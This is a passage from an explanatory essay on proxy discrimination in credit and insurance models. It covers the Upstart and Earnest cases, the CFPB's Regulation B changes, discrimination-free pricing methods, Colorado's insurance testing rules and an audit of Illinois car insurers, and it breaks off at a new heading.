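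Upstart therefore has the better statistical argument about which model is more accurate. But Relman Colfax was asking whether the difference would matter in practice, and a difference can be statistically certain yet too small to matter. Upstart trains its existing model to minimize this measure of error, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. If every statistically certain loss of accuracy rules out an alternative, a lender can search carefully for fairer models and never adopt one. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warned that such testing could become "window-dressing".

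The range of chance variation is still an odd measure of what matters in practice, because it shrinks as testing improves. With 15 portions instead of five, Relman Colfax put the range at closer to 5 points, although it thought that figure was probably too narrow. A lender that tests its model more thoroughly would therefore have less room to adopt a fairer one. It would make more sense to set a limit on lost profit before the search begins. Some lenders already do something similar. They accept an alternative model if it loses no more accuracy than they would tolerate in an aging model before rebuilding it.

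Relman Colfax also compared a baseline model with a less discriminatory alternative on loans from a later period. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on loans from the original period, but only 0.4 points higher on the later loans. This supports the view that small differences may not last, though the test was imperfect because the researchers had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

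Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended a procedure instead of Model 2. Upstart adopted most of the procedure but rejected the standard for acceptable error. The two sides still disagreed when the review ended in March 2024, and no court settled the dispute.

### Earnest and the college default rate

Earnest, a student loan company, used the Cohort Default Rate in its model for refinancing student loans. This is a federal figure for how many of a college's former students default on their loans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, that using the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white applicants. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million.

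The default rate is a fact about a college and may well predict repayment. But a lender that uses it judges applicants by what their classmates did, much as the Los Angeles pension fund based each woman's contributions on the average woman's lifespan. The settlement doesn't give the size of the disparity or the predictive value of the input, so the case provides little evidence of how good or bad the input was.

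People chose the inputs and weights in Earnest's refinancing model, although the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the case as one about artificial intelligence. Earnest stopped using the default rate in September 2017. Until 2018, its staff could also override the models, for example by offering better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and they had no written policy on when to make such exceptions.

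In its complaint, the state objected to Earnest's failure to test for disparate impact, and also alleged that Earnest broke the law every time it used the default rate. The law firm Hudson Cook is therefore only partly right to read the complaint as being about the lack of testing rather than the default rate itself. The settlement bans Earnest from using either the default rate or college rankings in future models, even if a test result is favorable.

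Until June 2023 Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, without looking at their finances. Massachusetts alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. Regulation B allows lenders to consider immigration status, and under its official commentary, refusing a noncitizen isn't automatically discrimination by national origin. The state's case was therefore stronger against the automatic refusal than against the use of immigration status. Under the settlement, Earnest can't use such a rule to reject people before a full assessment, but the settlement doesn't stop the company from considering immigration status during one.

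Earnest also had trouble explaining its rejections. When employees turned down an application, they picked the reasons from a menu that sometimes left out some of the educational inputs. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. An applicant whose college had lowered their score might therefore have received a false explanation and tried to fix the wrong problem.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

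On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. The CFPB proposed matching changes to Regulation B that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

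Regulation B had long said that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact liability. The new version says that the Act provides no such test. If that is right, the Act no longer requires a lender to adopt a model like Model 2, however small the loss of accuracy.

The rule also narrows the law on proxies. Relman Colfax had treated a close proxy as a form of direct discrimination, even if no one intended it. Under the new commentary, a neutral input that acts as a proxy is illegal only if the lender designed or applied it to intentionally favor or harm a protected group. A lender that trains a model to predict default usually has no such intention, even if the model reconstructs race. It is unclear what happens when a lender tests its model, finds a proxy and keeps using it, and that uncertainty could discourage lenders from testing.

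Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

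Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the CFPB may win, because the Act lacks the wording about effects that usually supports disparate impact claims. Even if the CFPB loses, the Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, including one that a court later strikes down. Borrowers may therefore be unable to recover damages for what lenders do before such a ruling.

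Much of Regulation B remains in force. Lenders still can't use race or sex to decide who gets a loan, can't lower an applicant's score for old age, and must give reasons for refusals. Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law does cover disparate impact. No agency can overrule that decision, though an agency can stop bringing cases. The Fair Housing Act doesn't cover ordinary personal loans or student loan refinancing, the products at issue with Upstart and Earnest.

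State law matters more for those loans. Massachusetts argued that Earnest had broken the federal Act, which would now be harder to show. It also argued that using the college default rate was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law, and that argument doesn't depend on Regulation B. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that set out how disparate impact works under its discrimination law, including in lending. A company that uses one model nationwide still has a reason to test it for disparate impact, since a single state can demand the results, as Massachusetts did when it required Earnest to test its models every year.

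## Keeping an input but removing its proxy effect

A company that discovers a partial proxy among its inputs can keep the input but count only the part of its effect that doesn't come from the protected characteristic. In the worked example with groups A and B, an insurer would charge 100 for poor credit instead of the 142 it charges when it leaves group membership out of its model.

### Fit with the characteristic, predict without it

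Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a two-step method for keeping an input but removing its proxy effect. A company first fits its model with the protected characteristic included, so that each of the other inputs carries only its own effect. It then makes predictions with the protected characteristic set to the population average for everyone.

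In the example, the fitted model is 500, plus 100 for poor credit, plus 100 for belonging to B. Half the customers belong to B, so the insurer replaces each customer's group value with 0.5. The model then gives 550 for good credit and 650 for poor credit, whichever group the customer belongs to.

| Inputs that affect the price | Good credit | Poor credit | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Typical error |
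|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only (blind model) | 533 | 675 | 562 | 618 | 57 | 46 |
| Credit, without its proxy effect | 550 | 650 | 570 | 610 | 40 | 50 |
| Neither credit nor group | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 | 0 | 83 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between what customers pay and what they cost. Removing the proxy effect raises it from 46 to 50, while banning credit raises it to 83.

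Pope and Sydnor make the same argument with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American system that dates from a 1993 law. States use it to rank unemployment claimants by how likely they are to exhaust their benefits, and to refer those with high scores to job-search help (Coffey Communications, *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models*, 2007). Those claimants have to take part, so a proxy effect could determine who is required to. Pope and Sydnor's method eliminates proxy effects and keeps accuracy that would be lost by banning the contentious inputs.

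The method uses the same two models that Huang and Hooker compare to test for proxies, but the insurer sets its prices from the second model instead of only checking the first.

### A formula for any model

Putting in 0.5 for group membership works when the model has a single coefficient for the group. A neural network or a set of decision trees has no such coefficient, and it may give strange results for a customer who is half in B. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give a general version. The insurer calculates what the customer would cost as a member of each group, then averages the results:

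h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d), summed over every group d

Here x stands for the customer's permitted inputs, such as good credit, and d for a value of the protected characteristic, such as A or B. The best-estimate price μ(x, d) is the expected claims of people in group d with inputs x. P(d) is the share of all customers in group d, and h(x) is the price the customer pays. For good credit, h(x) is 500 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.5, or 550.

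As in the first worked example, a blind model also averages the prices for each group, but its weights depend on the customer's other inputs:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x), summed over every group d

P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with inputs x. For good credit, the weights are two-thirds for A and one-third for B, which gives 533. Lindholm and colleagues use the same weights for everyone.

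They illustrate the difference with made-up health insurance data in which women make up 85% of smokers, 30% of non-smokers and 45% of all customers. Women also claim more often than men, whether or not they smoke. An insurer that ignores sex would calculate an average of 0.229 claims per smoker and 0.176 per non-smoker, a difference of 30%. If it weights both averages as though women made up 45% of each group, the figures become 0.200 and 0.184. The difference falls to 9% because most of it came from the higher share of women among smokers.

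A second, simulated portfolio includes the costs of childbirth for women aged 20 to 40. If most smokers of that age are women, a blind model will charge young smokers, including men, extra for childbirth. The corrected price spreads the cost over everyone in the age range, whether they smoke or not.

The formula also means a regulator doesn't have to sort inputs into proxies and genuine predictors. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, a customer's native language can indicate race but has little to do with claims, while diabetes may be related to both. An insurer could leave both inputs in its model. Language would have almost no influence on the price, while diabetes would keep the influence that comes from the illness itself.

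Under certain assumptions, the corrected price has a causal meaning. It is the amount a customer would be expected to claim if her credit were set to poor without changing her group. This requires that no unmeasured factor affects both credit and claims. That is doubtful for credit scores, since a lack of savings could both lower a score and lead to more claims. Lindholm and colleagues point out that even if the causal interpretation fails, the price still contains no guess about the customer's group.

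There is some evidence that the correction matters in practice. *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (City, University of London, 2023) reports that in one real car insurance portfolio, standard models would have charged young members of an ethnic minority more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on prices. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie proposed two algorithms that remove the proxy effects of race from decisions about whom to detain before trial. In New York City, both would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than the algorithms in common use. Yang and Dobbie also explain why banning every proxy isn't realistic, quoting a research director at Philadelphia's probation department: "If you wanted to remove everything correlated with race, you couldn't use anything."

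### Why a gap remains

The correction removes the 17 that the proxy effect added to the gap between the average premiums of A and B. The other 40 remains because poor credit itself adds to claims and is more common in B. The insurer could close the rest of the gap only by charging less than 100 for poor credit or by charging the two groups differently. For this reason, *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) treats proxy discrimination and differences between groups as separate problems.

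Removing a proxy effect can widen the gap between groups. In the earlier variation of the example, belonging to A rather than B adds 20 to claims. Poor credit then appears to add only 92 in the blind model, because most people with poor credit belong to B, which has lower claims. The correction restores the full 100, and the gap grows from 37 to 40. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment works the same way whichever group is at a disadvantage and does not try to correct for past or present injustice.

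The correction also doesn't stop a new input from widening the gap in premiums if that input genuinely explains a group's higher claims. Suppose, in the original example, the insurer discovers that the entire 100 for belonging to B is due to where people live. Claims are 125 higher in one area, where 90% of B but only 10% of A live. Once the insurer adds territory to its model, group membership has no remaining effect, so there is nothing to average out. The gap in premiums rises from 40 to 140, the full difference in claims. People who object only to proxies should accept this result, but it would probably alarm those who asked for the rule.

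The corrected price also fails to satisfy the usual statistical definitions of fairness between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* gives an example in which the natural price fails all three of the most popular definitions, a result that Lindholm and colleagues found puzzling. Denuit and colleagues favour a criterion called multicalibration, which requires that the people in each group who pay a given premium cost that amount on average. The corrected price of 550 fails this criterion because the customers who pay it cost an average of 500 in group A and 600 in group B.

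Any price that ignores group membership would fail in this example. Denuit and colleagues explain that a multicalibrated premium has to depend on the protected characteristic unless the premium already captures everything that characteristic reveals about claims. For instance, an insurer can't meet the multicalibration criterion for sex where the law forbids pricing by sex. They intend the criterion for characteristics that insurers may use but have to justify, such as disability in Europe.

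### Moving money between customers openly

A regulator who wants a gap smaller than 40 could require subsidies on top of the corrected prices. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) divides pricing into three steps. The insurer groups customers into classes, calculates a price for each class from its members' expected costs, and then adds transfers between classes.

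In the example, the insurer could add 20 to the price for good credit and take 30 off the price for poor credit. Customers with good credit outnumber those with poor credit 120 to 80, so the surcharges pay for the rebates. The prices become 570 and 620, the gap falls to 20, and the typical error rises from 50 to 64. If the insurer increases the transfers until everyone pays 590, the gap closes and the error rises to 83. Dropping credit would have the same result.

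Hansen and colleagues work out which changes in each group's average price such transfers can achieve, and how far individual prices must move from individual costs to achieve them. The answers depend on how the groups are spread across the classes. If every class had the same mix of groups, no transfer between classes could favour one group over another. They also show that two ways of classifying customers can separate the groups equally well but require very different losses of accuracy to reach the same target. A regulator therefore can't estimate the loss of accuracy just by measuring how well the classes separate the groups.

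Transfers that balance across the insurer's current customers may stop balancing if the mix of customers changes. If half of its future customers had poor credit, it would collect an average of 10 per customer in surcharges but pay out an average of 15 in rebates. A regulator would therefore have to specify the population across which transfers must balance. Explicit transfers still have an advantage over a ban on using credit, because they show how much people with good credit are subsidising people with poor credit, while a ban creates a similar subsidy without showing the amount.

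### Using race or sex to train the model

To remove a proxy effect, a company has to use the characteristic that the law requires it to ignore. IZA World of Labor (2021) reports that governments following privacy laws such as the EU's have made it unlawful to include sex, age or ethnicity in models that predict who will stay unemployed. Xiang warns in the Tennessee Law Review that American law could permit biased algorithms while treating attempts to correct them as discrimination. The US housing department proposed a rule that would have shielded algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies. The blind credit model might have qualified for that protection, depending on whether credit counted as a close proxy. The corrected model would not have qualified if fitting it with group membership counted as using a protected characteristic.

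The main reply is that using a characteristic to estimate the effects of other inputs is different from using it to decide what someone pays. Two customers with the same credit pay the same corrected price whatever their group. The European rules on sex seem to allow the method, since they let insurers use sex internally as long as no individual's price depends on it. Prince and Schwarcz, in the Iowa Law Review, go further and suggest that regulators could require firms to collect data on protected characteristics and use models that isolate the predictive power of the other inputs.

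American law on race is harder to predict. Courts have increasingly rejected numerical weights for race in university admissions, whatever their purpose, and a court might see a model trained on race as similar. The corrected model gives nobody points for race, which weakens the comparison. *Race-Aware Algorithms* also disputes the idea that an algorithm is neutral until somebody considers race, because people have already made choices in designing it. The admissions cases concern the constitutional duty of equal protection, which binds governments, so a private insurer would have to worry mainly about discrimination statutes.

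Courts have sometimes accepted the use of a protected characteristic to improve accuracy. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a tool that predicts reoffending to use sex as an input, reasoning that it would otherwise misclassify both men and women. But the defendant had not argued that this violated equal protection, so the decision is a limited precedent.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that hiding race from a predictor can harm the people this is supposed to protect. They think someone who cares about fairness should fit the same model as someone who doesn't, then decide how to use its predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In their data on college admissions, including race could improve both efficiency and equity.

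Blinding does this kind of harm when the same input value predicts different outcomes in different groups. Suppose applicants from group A had more coaching for a test than applicants from group B, so that among applicants with a certain score, 70% of those from A would graduate and 80% of those from B would. If three-quarters of the applicants with that score come from A, a model that doesn't use group membership predicts a 72.5% chance of graduating for all of them. A college that requires a 75% chance would reject the applicants from B even though they meet its standard.

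Pope and Sydnor's method would not fully solve this problem, since it also gives everyone with the same score the same prediction. It applies only the first half of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, that the protected characteristic belongs in the training data. The second half, using race in the prediction and possibly in the cut-off, is much harder to defend legally. Predicting with group membership also doesn't always help the disadvantaged group on its own. In the insurance example, it would raise B's average premium from 610 to 660.

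Better data on individuals might achieve some of the same benefit without using race in the decision. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proposes acquiring more data about people in disadvantaged groups. A college that knew how much coaching each applicant had received would have less need to guess from race.

### When the data on race are wrong

An insurer that infers race from names and addresses will mislabel some customers. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* explains that wrong labels mix the true effects of different groups, and that this mixing is separate from the random noise of a small sample. Adding data on more customers labeled the same way therefore won't fix it.

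Labeling errors can greatly weaken the correction. Suppose the insurer mislabels 20% of each group, regardless of credit. If it averages over these labels instead of the true groups, good credit will cost about 539 and poor credit about 668. The difference is 129, so the insurer has removed only 13 of the 42 it meant to remove.

Accurate data on some customers' protected characteristics may be more useful than guesses about everyone's. *A new method for discrimination free insurance pricing and real-world impacts* (Richman, 2022) presents a multi-task neural network for insurers that have this data for only some customers. The network learns to predict claims and the protected characteristic together, so it can learn from customers who haven't disclosed the characteristic as well as those who have. This works best if the two groups are similar.

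### Balance, missing customers and several characteristics

The corrected prices may not bring in enough money. In the credit example the average stays at 590 because the effects of credit and group simply add up. In the smoking example, sex matters more among smokers than among non-smokers, and the corrected prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest three remedies:

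- The insurer can add the same amount to every premium. If the prices bring in too much instead, subtracting a flat amount could make some premiums negative.
- It can raise every premium by the same percentage, about 1.1% here.
- It can change the weights in the formula, for example by giving women 48.3% instead of 44.8%. With more than two groups, many sets of weights would balance the total, so Lindholm and colleagues choose the set closest to the real shares.

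Errors in the model are a more serious problem than a 1% shortfall, which is easy to correct. The formula requires a price for each customer as if they belonged to each group, including groups with few such customers. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses education as an input, with "girls' college" as one category. No man has attended one, so the insurer can't estimate what a man with that education would cost. It could drop the category, or assume the difference between men and women is the same for every kind of college, but it has no data to check that assumption.

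Such gaps become more common as the list of protected characteristics grows. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability, the insurer has to estimate 20 prices for each combination of permitted inputs. A flexible model can produce all 20, but some will be little better than guesses.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, require that the premium stay the same when a protected characteristic changes slightly. They recalculate the premium with adjusted probabilities, keeping these as close as possible to the real ones. If no single adjustment works for all the characteristics, they find one for each and combine them into a compromise. This compromise can't be fully insensitive to every characteristic, so a regulator would still have to decide how much sensitivity to tolerate.

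Miao and Pesenti also require the adjusted probabilities to preserve the expected losses of customers with the same permitted inputs, to avoid cross-subsidies. If the premium equals expected claims, this condition appears to restore the blind prices of 533 and 675. Their method therefore seems better suited to premiums that include a margin for unusually bad losses, where the protected characteristic could affect the size of the margin.

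### Competitors and later price changes

An insurer that removes a proxy effect when its rivals don't may lose money. A rival that keeps the blind model can charge customers with good credit 533 instead of 550. Once those customers leave, the first insurer has only customers with poor credit, who pay 650 but cost an average of 675. The correction is more likely to last if a regulator imposes it on every insurer.

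Even then, customers with good credit in group A cost the insurer 50 less than they pay, and those in group B cost it 50 more. An insurer that holds data on group membership could seek out the profitable customers, as European insurers can by using data on sex. A regulator could reduce this risk by having an outside body hold the data and give the insurer only the finished relativities.

Price optimisation can also undo the correction. Lindholm and colleagues describe how some insurers randomly vary renewal prices to learn how customers react. Suppose an insurer adds 10% to the corrected prices for customers who are unlikely to switch, and these customers make up a quarter of A and half of B at every credit level. The average premium becomes 584 in A and 641 in B, which returns the gap to 56, almost what it was under the blind model.

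There is little evidence on how often this would happen. Lindholm and colleagues leave market effects out of their analysis, and Boonen and colleagues set aside competition and customer loyalty when they compare methods of fair pricing. A regulator who requires the correction would need to examine the premiums customers pay as well as the model of expected claims.

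## Colorado's rule that insurers test their results

In 2021 Colorado passed a law that lets insurers use almost any data but makes them responsible for how their use of it affects different groups. The state planned detailed rules on how insurers must test for unfair results, but had not adopted them as of June 2026.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, ethnicity, color, national origin, religion, disability, sex, sexual orientation, or gender identity and expression. It covers marketing and claims handling as well as prices. Much of it concerns external consumer data, including data used to build "lifestyle indicators". It lists as examples credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, education, occupation, licences, civil judgments and court records. Car insurers have used some of these for decades,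 so the law covers established kinds of data as well as new ones.

Under the law, unfair discrimination includes any case with these four elements:

1. An insurer uses external consumer data, or a model that contains them.
2. The data or the model correlates with a protected characteristic.
3. The use has a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group.
4. That outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

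The elements don't include intent. Credit scores would easily meet the first three, so most disputes would be about the last one, which is hard to interpret because the law doesn't specify how to compare outcomes with losses. In the worked example, an insurer that prices on credit alone charges group B an average of 57 more than group A. B's claims cost 140 more, so the difference in prices doesn't exceed the difference in losses. But the insurer also charges 142 extra for poor credit, which adds only 100 to claims, so by that comparison the outcome does exceed the losses.

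### Protections for insurers

Insurers do not have to ask customers for their race or any other protected characteristic. They can also keep using traditional underwriting practices without testing them, unless those practices are part of a model that also uses external data. For example, a life insurer that combines medical history and credit scores in one model has to include both in the test.

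The commissioner must consult insurers and consumer representatives before making rules, consider whether the rules could threaten an insurer's solvency, and give insurers a reasonable time to fix a problem. Insurers may use data sources that the state's Division of Insurance has already assessed and found not to be unfairly discriminatory. These sources resemble an approved list, but insurers can use others too. The law does not cover title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies.

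The law also protects insurers by keeping whatever they give the Division under it confidential and barring its use as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish the data only in aggregated or anonymous form. These protections may make insurers more willing to look for problems. But journalists couldn't check a Colorado insurer's test results the way they used public filings to find out how Michigan insurers had replaced zip codes.

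### The argument for judging results

Gillis supports testing results mainly because a regulator can't tell what a model has learned by reading its list of inputs. The Boston mortgage data showed how ordinary inputs can together identify race. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model that can't use a predictive trait will rely on substitutes for it. If they are right, removing the best substitute mostly makes the model rely on the next best one.

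When insurers must test their results, the regulator doesn't have to anticipate each input they might use. For instance, the Division wouldn't have needed to anticipate State Farm's grid of 176,700 squares, because the test would have applied to the prices that the grid produced.

One objection is that a limit on the gap between groups works like a quota. Suppose Colorado allowed a gap of at most 5% of the average premium, which is 29.5 in the worked example. Poor credit is 40 percentage points more common in B, so an insurer pricing on credit could add at most 74 to the premium for poor credit, even though poor credit adds 100 to claims. The insurer would have to undercharge people with poor credit and charge everyone else more to make up the difference.

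The fourth element of Colorado's definition partly answers this objection, since it allows for differences in losses. Colorado could also use a gap only to decide which models need a closer look. The objection is stronger against a rule that treats a large gap as a violation. But even a limit that only triggers further testing could lead insurers to drop accurate inputs to stay below it.

### Governance rules, but no test

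Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 governs how insurers manage external data and the models that use that data. It originally covered only life insurers. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to car and health insurers on 20 August 2025, with effect from 15 October.

An insurer's board, or one of its committees, must oversee the use of external data, and senior managers must be accountable for it. The insurer must also keep an inventory of its models, record material changes, handle complaints and watch for models that become less accurate over time. It remains responsible for data and models it buys from other companies, according to the law firm blog InsureReinsure.

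Insurers must also have procedures to ensure that external data are "credible, relevant, and appropriate" for their purpose, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). This standard covers inputs, but each insurer applies it to its own data. The same amendment requires health insurers to involve a person in coverage decisions.

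The framework is narrower than the 2021 law because it is meant to detect unfair discrimination by race. Insurers must fix any such discrimination that their quantitative testing detects, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). But the Colorado Division of Insurance has not specified the tests. In October 2025 it excused life insurers from describing their testing in the reports due in December 2024 and December 2025. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) says they should expect to describe it in later reports.

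The Division then dropped that deadline. On 10 June 2026 it reissued the bulletin, extending the waiver to car and health insurers and keeping it in force until testing rules exist, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The Division had begun to prepare a rule for car insurance. In April 2025 it was consulting on what data to collect from insurers, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) shows.

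### The draft test for life insurers

The most detailed test is in *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which the Colorado Division of Insurance released for life insurers in September 2023. Under the draft, insurers would infer each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and address, then test their decisions once a year in two stages.

The first stage is a parity test. The insurer compares approval rates and premiums for Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants with those for white applicants, and may allow for the type and size of the policy and for age, sex and tobacco use. Testing stops if the differences are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. It also stops if a significant difference is below 5 percentage points in approval rates, or below 5% in premiums. The test is a version of conditional demographic parity, which requires groups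 to get the same results after allowing for factors that a regulator considers legitimate.

The wording of the premium limit is unclear. Read literally, it compares a group's premium with the average for all policies. In the worked example, B pays 4.8% more than the overall average, so the insurer could stop testing. But if the limit applies to the gap between A and B, as Huang and Hooker assume, the figure is 9.6% and the insurer has to continue. A small insurer might also stop too early, because it could have a gap of 15% but too few customers for the gap to be statistically significant.

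If the gap is large enough, the insurer then runs a proxy test. It fits one model of its decisions with all its inputs and another with race added, then compares the coefficients. If the coefficient of any external input changes, the insurer must treat that input as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem.

The proxy test has a serious flaw because it examines the insurer's premiums instead of its claims. In the worked example, premiums that depend only on credit produce no shift, so the credit-only insurer would pass despite the proxy effect in its prices. The FTC avoided this problem in 2007 by running its test on claims.

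Real pricing formulas are more complicated, and a straight-line regression fits them imperfectly, so the coefficients will usually change a little when an insurer adds race. Under the draft, even a small change counts. The test could therefore miss a real proxy and flag an input that isn't one.

The result also depends on what counts as external data, since only those inputs can fail the proxy test. The 2021 law lists court records as external. But the draft treats an adult felony conviction as a traditional factor if it is directly related to mortality. It also treats driving records, prescription history and income reported on the application as traditional factors. An insurer could therefore keep using such a conviction even if the test showed it to be a proxy for race.

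Life insurers proposed their own version of the test in June 2024. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, it would let them choose from more control variables and more ways of inferring race, and would also control for the model's own output. Controlling for the output would remove most of the test's value, because the test would then mainly detect staff who depart from the model. If an insurer sets its prices entirely from a model's score, people with the same score pay the same price, so the test would show no racial gap, whatever the score is based on.

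### New York and Colorado's newer law

New York took a more flexible approach. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, on external data and artificial intelligence in underwriting and pricing. The letter encourages insurers to check whether their decisions have disproportionate adverse effects on protected groups or on similarly situated customers, but it does not prescribe a method. Insurers don't have to collect more data on protected characteristics to do this, and they may infer them with accepted statistical methods, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* explains.

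A proposed version of New York's guidance from January 2024 suggested several measures, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates. But as Huang and Hooker note, it let insurers decide whether to compare whole groups or only people with the same legitimate risk factors. That choice can make a gap disappear, as it did in the worked example. New York's guidance has the advantage that insurers can already follow it, but an insurer with that much choice may be able to pick a test it will pass.

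Colorado has since passed a broader law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). From 1 January 2027, it will apply to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other services. Companies will have to tell people that they use such software. If a decision goes against someone, the company will have to explain what part the software played and, on request, disclose the types and sources of the personal data it used. The person will also be able to have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review. The law does not require companies to compare results between groups.

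Insurers subject to the 2021 law automatically count as complying with the new one in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff. If an insurer's software rejects a job applicant, the applicant will therefore have a right to an explanation that someone refused a policy may not have. The new law allows but doesn't require the insurance commissioner to make similar rules on notices to customers. The exemption applies even though the state hasn't finished the testing rules that the 2021 law requires.

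### An audit of 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker applied both kinds of test to the quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois car insurers. Each company had quoted prices for the same imaginary driver across 923 zip codes. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents are not white, the average premium was $482 a year, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. But the state's figure for average claims per insured car, which Huang and Hooker call state risk, was only 12% higher in those zip codes.

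For the parity test, Huang and Hooker fitted this equation to each insurer's quotes:

log(premium) = a + b × (minority zip code) + c × log(state risk) + d × (Chicago)

The minority and Chicago terms each equal 1 for zip codes in that category and 0 for others. The coefficient b measures the gap that remains after accounting for state risk and location in Chicago. An insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is within $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and that each group's average is at least 80% of the other's. The 5% limit comes from Colorado's draft, and the 80% limit comes from employment law.

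Every insurer failed. Policyholders in minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 more a year than those in white zip codes of comparable risk. But half of the insurers would have passed under the 80% limit alone.

"Comparable risk" also has a narrow meaning here. The state's figure combines all insurers' claims from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, so the figure may not match what any one insurer paid out. Risk varies between streets and people within a zip code, and one hypothetical driver can't represent everyone who lives there. Some of the gap could come from legitimate factors that the equation leaves out. Huang and Hooker present the audit as an illustration of their method, not as a definitive finding against any insurer. An insurer's regulator could run a much better version with actual policies and claims.

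### Standard errors without chance

A standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate. Chance affects a regression on claims because two identical drivers can have different luck, but an insurer gives the same profile the same quote every time. The audit equation therefore fails to explain some of the variation in prices only because it is simpler than the insurer's formula.

The usual calculation of the standard error treats this misfit as random noise of the same typical size everywhere. But the chance actually comes from which profiles or places the auditor happened to sample, and the size of the misfit can vary. If minority zip codes are concentrated in a few territories with unusual surcharges, for example, the equation may fit them much worse than other places. Huang and Hooker therefore use a sandwich estimator, a formula that allows for this variation. For individual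 insurers, the corrected standard error ranged from 31% smaller than the usual one to 78% larger. The correction didn't change any verdict in the parity test, because the gaps were so large.

It mattered far more in the proxy test, which compares a coefficient between two regressions on the same prices. If an unusual sample of zip codes pushes the coefficient up in one regression, it pushes it up in the other as well. The difference between the two is therefore much more stable than either coefficient:

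variance of the difference = variance 1 + variance 2 − 2 × covariance

Suppose the two coefficients each have a standard error of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with each other. If an auditor leaves out the covariance, the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41. With the covariance, it is √(2 − 1.98), or about 0.14. In the Illinois data, the correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. For one Metropolitan company, the coefficient on state risk shifted by 12.5%. The usual formula put that shift at 1.34 standard errors, which chance could explain, while the corrected formula put it at 15.73.

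All 34 shifts were statistically significant under the corrected formula, whereas none were under the usual one. The 16 flagged insurers are those whose shifts also exceeded the 10% threshold. Huang and Hooker chose that threshold using their own judgement, and some companies fell close to it. One Geico company was flagged at 10.2%, while another Metropolitan company, at 9.3%, was not.

The statistical correction is convincing, but the 16 flags are less informative than they appear. The input being tested is the state's claims figure, so a flag doesn't identify a rating factor the insurer could remove. The proxy test also largely repeats the parity test. When an auditor adds the minority variable, the coefficient on state risk falls by b multiplied by a number that depends on how strongly state risk and minority population are correlated. That number is nearly the same for every insurer,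 about 0.09, because they all quoted prices for much the same zip codes. Any insurer with a racial gap will therefore also show a shift in the coefficient on state risk.

Whether the shift exceeds 10% depends partly on how steeply the insurer's prices rise with state risk. USAA Casualty was flagged although its gap was only $35 a year, one of the smallest, while the Metropolitan company that was not flagged had a gap of $120. A regulator who investigated only the flagged insurers would miss some of the largest gaps.

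Statistical significance also matters less as audits become more complete. An auditor who can get a quote for every zip code in a state doesn't have to worry about which ones were sampled. The regulator still has to decide how large a gap or shift to accept.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

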